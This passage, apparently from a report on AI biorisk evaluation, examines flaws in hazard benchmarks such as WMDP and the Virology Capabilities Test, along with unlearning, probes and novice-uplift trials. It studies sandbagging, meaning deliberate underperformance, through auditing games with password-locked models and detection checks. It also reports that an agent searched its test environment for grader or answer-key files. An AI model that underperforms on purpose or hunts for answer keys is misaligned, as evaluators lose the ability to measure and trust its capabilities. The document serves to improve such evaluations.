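The team then gave three models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. All three got 405 questions right, or 32% of the set. If their successes had been unrelated, we would expect all three to get only about 179 questions right (0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501 × 1,273). The models seem to have been responding to the same features of the options.

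Leaked items are unlikely to explain Llama 3.3's score, which was the highest of the three. Its developer says its training data ends in December 2023, and WMDP came out in March 2024. This reasoning doesn't apply to newer models, whose training data may include the whole benchmark.

Now suppose a model knows no biology but has the same knack for reading the options. It gets those 405 questions right and guesses the other 868:

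405 + 0.25 × 868 = 622

622 / 1273 ≈ 49%

The usual correction for guessing would give this model a score of 0.32, which would normally indicate knowledge of roughly a third of the material. A score around 50% on WMDP's biology questions is therefore very weak evidence of knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a cleaned set. The table shows the effect on the score of a 6.9-billion-parameter model they had trained on unfiltered text. This time the model saw the questions as well as the options.

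| Questions | Number | Accuracy, % | Guess-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,273 | 52.79 | 0.37 |
| Answerable from the options alone | 405 | 73.33 | 0.64 |
| Cleaned set | 868 | 43.20 | 0.24 |

Using the cleaned set lowers the estimate of this model's knowledge by about a third. A stronger model's estimate would fall less, because it would also get most of the remaining questions right.

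The cleaned set probably still contains clues. Llama 3.3 got about 696 questions right (54.67%) from the options alone, so it must have got about 291 of the 868 remaining questions right, or 34%. The figures for the other two models are 29% and 27%. These figures are probably too low, because the team chose which questions to remove based on what the same three models got right. A fairer check would use a fourth model that had no part in the selection.

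Cloze scoring is another remedy, because the model can't compare options that it never sees.

### When success without the question reflects knowledge

Removing every question that a model can answer from the answer options alone may also remove good questions. A student who sees the options "1914, 1915, 1917, 1918" would need to know some history to guess that the question is about the First World War. Balepur and colleagues have made this objection in two papers.

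In the 2024 paper, the options-only score was significantly above the baseline in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. To find out why, Balepur and colleagues asked each model to write a question that would fit the options and then answer it. Models generally scored higher this way than when given an unrelated question from the same test. The researchers also read a sample of LLaMA-2 70B's questions. In 43 cases the model had written an answerable question and picked the right option, and 42% of those questions meant the same as the original. They concluded that reconstructing the question could explain only part of the models' success.

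Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) make a stronger case in a later paper, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. They gave 12 newer models only the answer options from school, college and graduate-level tests, and read samples of the models' written reasoning. Sometimes a model tried to guess the missing question. When it then chose the right option, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time on school science and 77% on college subjects. When it chose a wrong option, its guess matched 9% and 13% of the time. Models that relied on superficial clues were more likely to be wrong.

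Some of the successes did come from superficial clues. One question asked which item would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. A model that saw only the options chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle. Balepur and colleagues recommend reading the model's written reasoning to decide which questions to repair, though they accept that it may not show how the model reached its answer.

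They did not test WMDP, but the audit gives some evidence in both directions. The longest-answer rule requires no knowledge of biology, and the three models beat it by only 4 to 9 points, so clues such as length could account for most of their success. To check this, an evaluator could give a model the options alone and score only the questions whose longest option is wrong. A model that relied on length would do badly on these questions, while one that used its knowledge would still beat chance.

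The 405 questions do measure some knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models without the relevant biology texts, accuracy on these questions fell from 73% to between 49% and 57%. A score that depended only on superficial clues should have fallen much less. But 49% is about twice what guessing would give.

The objection is therefore partly right about WMDP, and throwing away the 405 questions would be a mistake. Evaluators should publish the full-set and cleaned-set scores side by side, and give most weight to the cleaned score when claiming that a model knows the material.

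### A harder test in virology

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is designed to avoid these problems by asking about practical laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each one without knowing who had written it. The team then dropped any question that non-experts could answer with a web search. This left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

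Evaluators now generally give the model four to ten statements per question and award a mark only if it selects all the correct ones and no others, so guessing adds very little to its score.

Exact matching also makes superficial clues less useful. Suppose a question has seven statements, and clues in the wording let a model judge each one correctly 70% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the model gets the whole question right 0.7^7, or about 8%, of the time. By contrast, length alone raised the score on WMDP's biology questions from 25% to 46%. An options-only run would still be worthwhile, since clues that reveal the answer to a whole question would help a model in either format.

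SecureBio also gave virologists questions from their own areas of expertise, and they averaged 22.1%. The table compares this with model scores. Its last four rows come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the company's first model with public weights. Reflection AI used only the 107 questions without images from the second version of the VCT, which was released in July 2026 and has 279 questions in total.

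| Test-taker | Version | Score, % |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own fields | Original | 22.1 |
| OpenAI's o3 (2025) | Original | 43.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 48 |
| Latest models in May 2026 | Original | 55–61 |
| Experts | Second, text only | 21.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Second, text only | 50.5 |
| Beam | Second, text only | 52.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | Second, text only | 56.4 |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, and the range for May 2026 is from Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for that OpenAI model without Codex, the software that lets it work as an agent. Meta's coding model did less well, scoring roughly level with the human experts in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*.

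Scores from the two versions aren't strictly comparable, but the best models with public weights seem close to the leading commercial ones on this material. With 107 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 5 points, so the results don't show which of the three models in the last rows is best.

### Why experts score only 22%

Specialists average 22% on the test in their own field. The answer key may be flawed, but SecureBio explains the low score differently. Each official answer represents a consensus among several virologists, and individual experts were worse than expected at identifying that consensus. Models may identify it better because they have learned from the writings of the whole field. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models are on a par with teams of top virologists, which supports this explanation.

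The exact-match rule also makes the gap look larger than it is. If every question had seven statements and each judgement were independent, someone who judged 81% of statements correctly would score about 22%, and someone who judged 92% correctly would score about 55%. So the experts could have failed most questions even if they judged most statements correctly.

Neither explanation rules out mistakes in the answer key. SecureBio found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the official answer, and it asks how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard. Until these cases are settled, nobody knows what a model with perfect knowledge would score. If the key were wrong or debatable for a fifth of the questions, the highest meaningful score would be around 80%, and a model at 61% would have about 19 points left to gain instead of 39.

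Other tests in the field have the same problem at the top of the scale. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Bryce Cai of SecureBio describes many biology tests as "pretty much saturated". The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has 100 practical questions in the same format as the VCT. The 13 models that Reflection AI compared on it all scored between 48% and 61%. The top five were within one point of each other, so the test can no longer rank the leaders, even though they score only about 60%.

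Refusals can also distort scores on these tests, even though the answers come from a fixed list. In one evaluation, SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions on the human-pathogen test and a similar molecular biology test, but did very well on the questions they answered. Reflection AI counts any reply that doesn't match the answer key as wrong on these tests and doesn't report refusals separately, so a model that often refused would score as if it lacked the knowledge. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio also had access to a helpful-only version, which removes most of the uncertainty caused by refusals.

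### Practical skill and planning

Even a flawless set of proxy questions measures only part of what an attack would require. A VCT question describes the problem, includes the relevant image and lists the possible explanations, whereas someone in a laboratory has to notice that an experiment has failed, decide which details matter, describe them, and carry out the advice themselves. Cai points out that the VCT is also limited to single questions rather than conversations.

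SecureBio partly accepts the objection that only a trained person could ask such detailed questions, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can help a beginner reach the point where expert advice becomes necessary. How much the advice then helps is a separate question. Novices who took the test with a model's help averaged only 28%, according to Hindustan Times.

A question set also largely fails to test planning, because it tests each decision separately. Reflection AI's results suggest that a model can be better at answering questions than at carrying out a longer task. Beam ranked first of 13 models on the human-pathogen questions, but eleventh on a task where an agent uses software to design DNA fragments that can be joined into a longer sequence. The comparison is rough, because Beam's lead on the questions was tiny and the design task covered only ten sequences.

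Some tests come closer to real work while keeping a fixed list of answers. ProtocolQA, which Meta used for its coding model, has 82 questions based on published laboratory procedures. Its writers changed or left out a step in each procedure, and the model must work out which step to correct. This tests diagnosis rather than recall, though a model that remembers the original procedure may only need to spot the difference.

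The VCT also excludes a small part of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous, and all the methods it covers are in daily use for beneficial research. A high score shows that a model can give expert advice on related methods. Without access to a private test, evaluators can only infer whether the model would do equally well on the excluded material.

### How little chemistry there is

WMDP has about a third as many questions on chemistry as on biology, and O'Brien and colleagues audited only the biology questions. Until someone runs the same checks on the chemistry questions, there is no basis for assuming that a chemistry score of 50% means more than a biology score of 50%. Epifantsev and colleagues also found that many of the chemistry questions depend on their answer options, which makes cloze scoring a less practical remedy in chemistry.

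Companies also report more testing for biology than for chemistry. Reflection AI tested Beam on biology with four sets of knowledge questions, two tasks for agents, BioTIER's refusal prompts and a small trial with human participants. Its only test of chemistry knowledge was WMDP's 408 chemistry questions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) covers chemical risks in part of one page, then describes several separate tests for biology.

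Beam scored 62.4% on the chemistry questions, and the models compared with it ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. GPT-4 scored 64.7% in 2024, according to Li and colleagues. Beam is a much newer model built for reasoning, so it probably doesn't know less chemistry than GPT-4. Reflection AI compared the probabilities of the four letters without letting the models reason first, which may have lowered the scores.

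Reflection AI concludes, partly from an outside evaluation, that Beam's chemical knowledge "remains at the level of general, publicly available science". The 408 questions are poor evidence for this, because even a perfect score on proxy questions couldn't show whether a model's knowledge goes beyond that level.

Newer question sets help a little with chemistry. Scale AI's DualChem still separates strong models, and most of the hazard questions in the study by Jin and colleagues are about chemistry. But none of these tests combines practical troubleshooting questions in chemistry with a score for specialists working in their own field, as the VCT does for virology.

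### Publishing the questions or keeping them secret

O'Brien and colleagues could audit WMDP only because its questions are public. They could count the longest answers, remove the weak questions and show examples of what was wrong without anyone's permission, and other researchers can repeat their work.

A public question can end up in training data, where a model may learn the answer without learning the subject. Publishing questions also risks misuse, especially for practical tests, because a VCT question with its answer gives expert advice on a laboratory problem, while a WMDP question usually reveals only one fact.

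A secret question set avoids both risks at first, but outsiders have to trust whoever holds it. They can't tell whether the answer key contains mistakes or whether the longest answer is usually right. Much of what they know comes from the developers' own reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) examines how much OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclosed about their methods in three such reports, and says these documents make outside review possible.

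Private questions also become less secret with use, because the company receives a copy of each one an evaluator sends through its interface. Agents may even look for the answers during a test. In Reflection AI's DNA design task, Beam searched its working environment for files whose names suggested graders, rubrics or expected answers. It found nothing useful, but a careless evaluator might have left the answer key there.

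Several projects have chosen a middle course between publishing their questions and keeping them all private. Li and colleagues kept some of WMDP's questions private. Marshall and colleagues offer BioTIER's prompts to AI developers for testing before release and publicly track the results. SecureBio issues dated versions of its tests, so readers can tell when two scores come from different questions.

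Whoever holds a private question set can also publish the results of the six checks without revealing any questions. The options-only score, the accuracy of the longest-answer rule and the share of answers that reviewers disputed would fit in a few lines. Readers could then work out what a model with no knowledge would score, as they now can for WMDP's biology questions.

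## Checking whether a low score means the knowledge is absent

Suppose a model gets 54 of 200 four-option questions right, or 27%. Corrected for guessing, the score is 0.03, with a 95% interval that reaches up to about 0.11. The model could know nothing, or it could know a tenth of the material. More questions would narrow the interval but wouldn't show why the score is low. The model may never have learned the subject, or later training may have suppressed what it learned. It may also handle the question format badly, or underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

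Evaluators can test these explanations by changing the conditions and watching how the score responds.

| Reason for the low score | Check | Result that points to this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Supply a passage that contains the answer | The model does well with the passage and badly without it |
| Suppressed knowledge | Retest after a little further training on unrelated text | The score recovers, although the text contained none of the answers |
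| Poor handling of the format | Ask harmless questions in the same format, and let the model practise the format | The model also does badly on harmless material it is known to have learned, and practice helps |
| Deliberate underperformance | Compare the score with chance, count how often the model picks each letter, and retest after training on a correct example | The score is well below chance, the answers bunch on a few letters, or the score jumps |

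### Models that never learned the subject

To test whether such checks work, researchers need models that lack knowledge for a known reason, such as the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained. The team listed 6,178 technical terms and removed every document that contained at least two of them, or 8–9% of the documents. In a weaker version, a second program rechecked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.

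The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the cleaned set of 868 WMDP biology questions, on the cloze version, and on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Random guessing would score about 25% on all three.

| Training text | Multiple choice, cleaned set | Cloze | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weaker filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

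The standard error of a cloze score near chance is about 1.3 points, so neither filtered model can be distinguished from a guesser on that test. On multiple choice, both score 9 or 10 points above chance. Leftover clues in the options could explain that whole excess, because Llama 3.3 got about 34% of the same cleaned questions right without seeing the questions. Knowledge of ordinary biology, which the filter mostly spared, may also help a model rule out some of the options. The multiple-choice score alone therefore doesn't show that the filter left an eighth of the knowledge in place.

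The filter could also have lowered the score by removing documents that contained quizzes, leaving the model less familiar with multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered and unfiltered models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice items, after removing those that covered the relevant biology. The unfiltered model's score rose from 43.6% to 45.6%, and the filtered model's from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap between them was almost unchanged, so unfamiliarity with the format can't explain it.

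### Ignorance and suppression under further training

The team also made models with suppressed knowledge, using a technique called circuit breaking. This technique trains a model that has already learned a subject to scramble its internal processing of that subject. On the ordinary tests, the suppressed models performed much like the filtered ones. They scored slightly lower on multiple choice and slightly higher on cloze questions, and their general knowledge was about as good.

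When the team trained both groups of models further on unrelated text, the suppressed models' scores on the subject soon recovered, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The unrelated text can't have taught the suppressed models the answers, so they must have had the knowledge all along.

The team then trained the models on scientific papers about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one update of the parameters) and about 300 million tokens. The suppressed models' scores recovered here too, while the filtered models' scores stayed low. A rise in score is harder to interpret in this check, because the model may be learning the subject for the first time.

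A rising score may not mean that the model has learned anything true. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, expecting this to further suppress their knowledge of the subject, but the scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more attuned to biology in general, and so better at using clues in the questions.

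Evaluators must use judgement to decide how many training steps to try before concluding that a model lacks the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone equipped to run 100 could probably run many more. They think good text on the subject would be harder to obtain than computing power. A different kind of training might also have recovered more knowledge, so the experiment gives only a lower limit on what a determined person could extract from the models.

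### The open-book test

The team wrote 1,000 more multiple-choice questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The closed-book version gave the model only the question and options, while the open-book version also included the summary, which contained the answer.

The filtered models did well when they were given the summary. They could read and reason about the subject but hadn't stored the facts. The models with circuit breaking did badly even though the summary contained the answer. An open-book test can therefore help distinguish ignorance from suppression, and it needs no further training. A bad open-book result doesn't identify the cause on its own, since a refusal, a formatting problem or sandbagging could also produce it.

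The result also makes a model's lack of knowledge less reassuring, since a search tool could supply the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the person using the model could also search, so the model might add little. None of the safeguards they tested held up when they combined further training with supplied text.

### Why unlearning is hard to measure

Researchers usually judge an unlearning method by how far it lowers a test score, but a method can lower the score in many ways without removing the knowledge.

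The 31.2% that Li and colleagues reported in 2024 for Zephyr-7B after unlearning may only partly reflect lost knowledge. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the same biology questions, and the filtered models that never learned the material scored 40–41%. If Zephyr-7B had lost only its knowledge of the subject, it should still have been able to use cues in the options and score about as well as the filtered models. Its lower score suggests that unlearning also disrupted how it answers such questions. The comparison is rough because the models differ in more than their exposure to biology.

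By 2025, when O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the field, other researchers had repeatedly restored suppressed knowledge with at most a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues also describe unlearning methods as prone to side effects and difficult to evaluate. With newer methods too, researchers can't tell from a low WMDP score alone whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden.

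A better evaluation would compare the unlearned model with a control model that never learned the subject. In an invented example, both score 27%, and the same short course of training raises the unlearned model to 55% and the control to 31%. The control gained only 4 points from the training, so most of the unlearned model's 28-point gain probably came from knowledge it already had. Such comparisons are rare because they require training a suitable control from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues have released theirs, partly for this purpose.

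Whether knowledge has been removed or only suppressed matters most for models that anyone can download. In 2026 RAND reported that the open-weight models it tested were about as capable as leading commercial ones, and that many capable actors could remove their safeguards at low cost.

### Information that a probe can decode

If answers and retraining are both unreliable guides, an evaluator might hope to look for the knowledge inside the model. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple formula that predicts something from the numbers h_1 to h_d in one of the model's layers:

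prediction = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + … + w_d h_d + b

The evaluator chooses the weights w and the constant b to fit examples with known answers, then tests the formula on new examples. If it predicts well, the layer contains information about the answer, but the model may not use that information.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) applied probes to Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Its developers had trained it without data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The researchers' framework, BioRiskEval, tests whether such a model can still predict the effects of mutations in human viruses and the virulence of influenza strains in mice.

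For mutations, Evo 2's own output had a rank correlation of only 0.034 with laboratory measurements, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A probe reached 0.159, about the same as a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. For virulence, the best probe reached a correlation of 0.46. Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 had probably acquired harmful knowledge despite the filtering.

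They also ran the same probes on Llama-3.1-8B, a text model not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2's correlations were 53% higher for mutations and 77% higher for virulence, which puts Llama's at about 0.10 and 0.26. Llama thus reached more than half of Evo 2's correlation on both tasks, probably because a probe learns from its own training examples. If similar sequences tend to have similar properties, and the model represents them similarly, a probe can make passable predictions without using any biological knowledge in the model.

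Only Evo 2's advantage over Llama is evidence of something Evo 2 learned. For virulence, the Evo 2 probe explains about 21% of the variation and the Llama probe about 7%, based on the squared correlations. The researchers fitted these probes on 37 examples and tested them on 332, all from influenza A, so the result may not apply to other viruses.

If a biological model can be downloaded, a person can run a probe on it and read off the prediction, so information the probe decodes may be useful even if the model never uses it. The prediction still has to be accurate enough to act on, and Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, consider a correlation of around 0.2 far too low for reliable misuse. A chatbot user normally needs the model to turn its stored knowledge into an answer, which a probe doesn't test.

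To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it inside the model and see whether the answers change. Epifantsev and colleagues did something like this when they switched off attention heads in Llama and found that the probability of the correct letter fell.

### Perplexity and internal features

*Is My Language Model a Biohazard?* (2025) used a simpler measure on twelve open-weight models. It calculated each model's perplexity on the structures of 2,000 chemicals, half of them toxic under an international labelling standard. All twelve models had lower perplexity on the toxic compounds, meaning those structures were easier for them to predict. The paper interprets this as a bias in the models' core knowledge that could help with hazardous tasks.

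The pattern is consistent, but it proves little about what the models could do. It may arise because people write more about toxic compounds, which the study hints at when it mentions patterns in the training data. A model can predict a compound's structure without being able to identify the compound as toxic, let alone explain how to make it. The standard's "health hazard" label also appears on petrol, so being in the toxic half of the list doesn't make a compound a potential weapon.

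DeLeeuw (2026), in *BioRefusalAudit*, compares a model's replies with its internal activity. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a longer list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. DeLeeuw sorted some of these features into five groups, including hazard vocabulary and refusal, and calculated

D = 1 − cos(f, Tᵀs)

Here f is the activity of the five groups, s describes the reply (such as a refusal, answer or hedge), and T is a table that translates between the two. D is close to 0 when the internal activity is what one would expect from the reply, and larger when it isn't. A refusal with a high D is supposed to be shallow, meaning that hazard features are still active inside the model.

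On one small Google model, D averaged 0.896 for the 59 prompts it answered and 0.249 for the 16 it refused, with no overlap. DeLeeuw calls this preliminary evidence that D can distinguish the two. But the formula for D includes the type of reply, so even if the features were identical for all 75 prompts, D would take one value for answers and another for refusals. The results were close to that pattern, with standard deviations of only 0.001 and 0.004 within the two groups.

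In a larger run on another Google model, hazard features stayed active in 39 of the 67 refusals of hazard-related prompts. This doesn't show that the model could have answered, since it has to detect a hazardous topic to refuse on that basis. The refusal features were also unreliable, because they were active while the model answered 82 of 100 harmless biology prompts.

DeLeeuw built the tool alone in a weekend and lists most of its weaknesses. Many of the features respond to general technical vocabulary, and when DeLeeuw fitted T on differently worded prompts, the harmless prompts no longer had the lowest values of D. Checking a refusal against internal activity is worth pursuing, but evaluators can't yet use these results to determine whether a model has hazardous knowledge.

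### Scoring worse than a guesser

A model that sandbags gives wrong answers to questions it could get right. If it overdoes this, the score itself can reveal it. Someone who guesses on 200 four-option questions should get about 50 right, and the standard deviation is

√(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.1

A model that gets 32 right is 18 / 6.1, or about 2.9, standard deviations below the expected score. Guessing would produce a score this low less than once in 500 tests. A model that scores this far below chance has normally recognised many of the right answers and avoided them. Psychologists use the same reasoning to identify people who fake memory loss.

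Evaluators should rule out some innocent explanations first. If a model refused 72 of the 200 questions and guessed on the other 128, it would get about 32 right, and counting the refusals as wrong would give the same suspicious total. A model that always picks A would also get 32 right if A were the correct answer to only 16% of the questions. Questions built around popular misconceptions can also lower an honest model's score below chance.

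The test detects only crude sandbagging. A model that knows every answer can score 50 by always picking C, if the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters. A model without the knowledge would be expected to get the same score, so comparing the total with chance can't distinguish the two. A model could also imitate a weaker model's results and get, say, 110 right, which is far above chance but well below its ability.

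Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the test on three small models, using ten-option questions on physics, law, psychology and economics. When told to underperform, the models never scored significantly below the chance level of 10% in any of the 12 combinations of model and subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. When told to pick the least likely answer instead, the same two mostly fell well below chance, and Qwen-2.5-7B's score in economics dropped from 54.6% to 2.4%. These two models could therefore avoid right answers, but a general instruction to do badly didn't make them do so.

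The third model, Llama-3-8B, did follow the instruction to underperform, mainly by favouring letters in the middle of the list. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) repeated the experiment with the options rotated to new positions. Llama chose E for 51.2% of the questions in the original order and 49.9% after the rotation, although the content at E had changed. After the rotation, it got 72.1% of questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

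The spread of letters can be summarised with normalised entropy:

H = −Σ q_i log q_i / log 10

Here q_i is the share of answers that are letter i, and 10 is the number of options. H is 1 if the model uses all ten letters equally and 0 if it always uses the same one. Llama's H fell from 0.972 under normal instructions to 0.681 under instructions to underperform.

An evaluator who already rotates the options to check for bias can calculate this without further testing. The result can justify further investigation, but it doesn't prove sandbagging. Only one model has shown the pattern, and nobody knows how often honest models bunch their answers when they are unsure. Cacioli expects the check to fail on more sophisticated models, which could choose wrong answers by their content.

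### UK AISI's auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the most demanding test of detection methods so far, run by the UK AI Security Institute with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A "red team" prepared five models. Two had learned to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team confirm that the ability was still there. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as using double negatives. A "blue team" had to work out which models were sandbagging.

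The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and probing the models' internals, and classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly labelled all three honest ones as sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

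The sandbagging models were hardest to catch when the red team had trained them to imitate a real, weaker model, because their mistakes looked like those of a system that didn't know the answers. Probes for deception worked better than reading transcripts and correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but the distracting habits also triggered them.

An earlier proposal was to add random noise to a model's parameters. Tice and Kreer (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, found that noise steadily lowers an honest model's performance but can raise a sandbagging model's, probably because it disrupts the underperformance before it destroys the ability. Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. It showed some promise, but they found no strong evidence that it would have changed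 the outcome.

Training a model on a single correct answer to a test question worked best and was enough to restore every sandbagging model's full performance. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. These results may overstate how well the method works, because password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform on their own. The team studied only ten models, including five from a practice game.

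We don't know how often models sandbag outside such experiments. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS of a report by the institute, states that as of January 2026 models could sometimes underperform when prompted to, but there was no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. This lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring because detection works so badly. Taylor and colleagues add that developers could cause sandbagging by accident. This might happen through shallow unlearning, or through training that stops a model from openly refusing but leaves it giving poor answers instead. The second possibility matters for helpful-only models because evaluators usually take a wrong answer from one as a sign of ignorance.

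An evaluator may not need to determine whether a model was sandbagging or confused by the task. If one worked example raises its score from 27% to 60%, the example can't have taught the model enough of the subject to explain the gain. In either case, 60% is the better estimate of what the model can do, and the evaluator should report it alongside the original score.

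## From test scores to real-world uplift

The best models now score far above specialist virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Inferring from these scores that a novice with one of these models could do more harm than before requires at least five assumptions. They are easier to see in a harmless case, such as a novice baker whose bread won't rise.

| Assumption | What it means for the baker |
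|---|---|
| The novice asks the right question | They think to ask about the yeast, and not only about the oven |
| The model gives a right answer | It explains that very hot water kills yeast |
| The novice recognises the answer as right | They pick it out from the other suggestions in the reply |
| The novice can carry it out | They can get the water to the right temperature and knead the dough properly |
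| The novice had no equally good source | A cookbook or a video would not have solved the problem as well |

A test score bears mainly on the second assumption. If the first four were independent, the chance of success with the model would be

P = a × c × r × e

where a is the chance of asking the right question, c of getting a right answer, r of recognising it and e of carrying it out. To take invented numbers, suppose a is 0.5, r is 0.6 and e is 0.2. A model that is right 60% of the time gives P = 0.036, and one that is right 90% of the time gives P = 0.054. The test score has risen by 30 points and the novice's chance of success by less than two. If the same person would have succeeded 4% of the time with a search engine, the better model multiplies their chances by only 1.35.

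### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested most of this chain at once. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The team randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the safety classifiers that might have blocked questions.

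The five tasks together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the team chose harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

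The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Task | Internet only, % | With models, % | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6 | 81.8 | 1.05 |
| Growing human cells | 55.3 | 68.8 | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4 | 15.6 | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8 | 18.2 | 1.54 |
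| Measuring RNA | 6.6 | 10.4 | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6 | 5.2 | 0.79 |

Five people in the internet group and four in the model group completed the core tasks. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, although the difference in growing cells was close (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the model group did significantly better at growing cells, with 79.7% succeeding compared with 62.5%. Among all participants, those in the model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

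Hong and colleagues then divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the other group reached the step. Models seem to have helped people start and get further, even on tasks that few people finished.

Records of how participants used the models suggest where the models failed to help. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. The group with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to hold a tool.

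### Nine completions

With only nine completions in total, the trial could have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the model group. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The figure 1.645 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and 1.282 gives the trial a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call its power. The planned rates give 72 people per group, close to the 75 that the team aimed for.

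If the true rate without models is 6.6%, as in the trial, and models double the odds of success, the rate with models would be 12.3%. Detecting that difference with 90% power would take about 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as took part. The team calculates that its trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

With five completions in the internet group, the model group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be significant. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times as high. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that models had no effect.

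Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimate that a participant with access to language models is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The previous interval also ends at 2.62, by coincidence.) The estimated probability of any benefit is 85.5%.

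This is the best single estimate of laboratory uplift for novices, but the team chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The estimate also can't be multiplied across tasks. Three gains of 1.42 would multiply to 2.9, but the same model's estimate for completing all three core tasks is 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions, alternating between access to models and access to only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one longer task, either with models or without. The study used eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and participants had up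 to 13 hours for the longest.

Models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, nearly three and a half times as high. The odds ratio was 4.16, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This ratio compares odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, although the paper's summary describes it as being 4.16 times more accurate.

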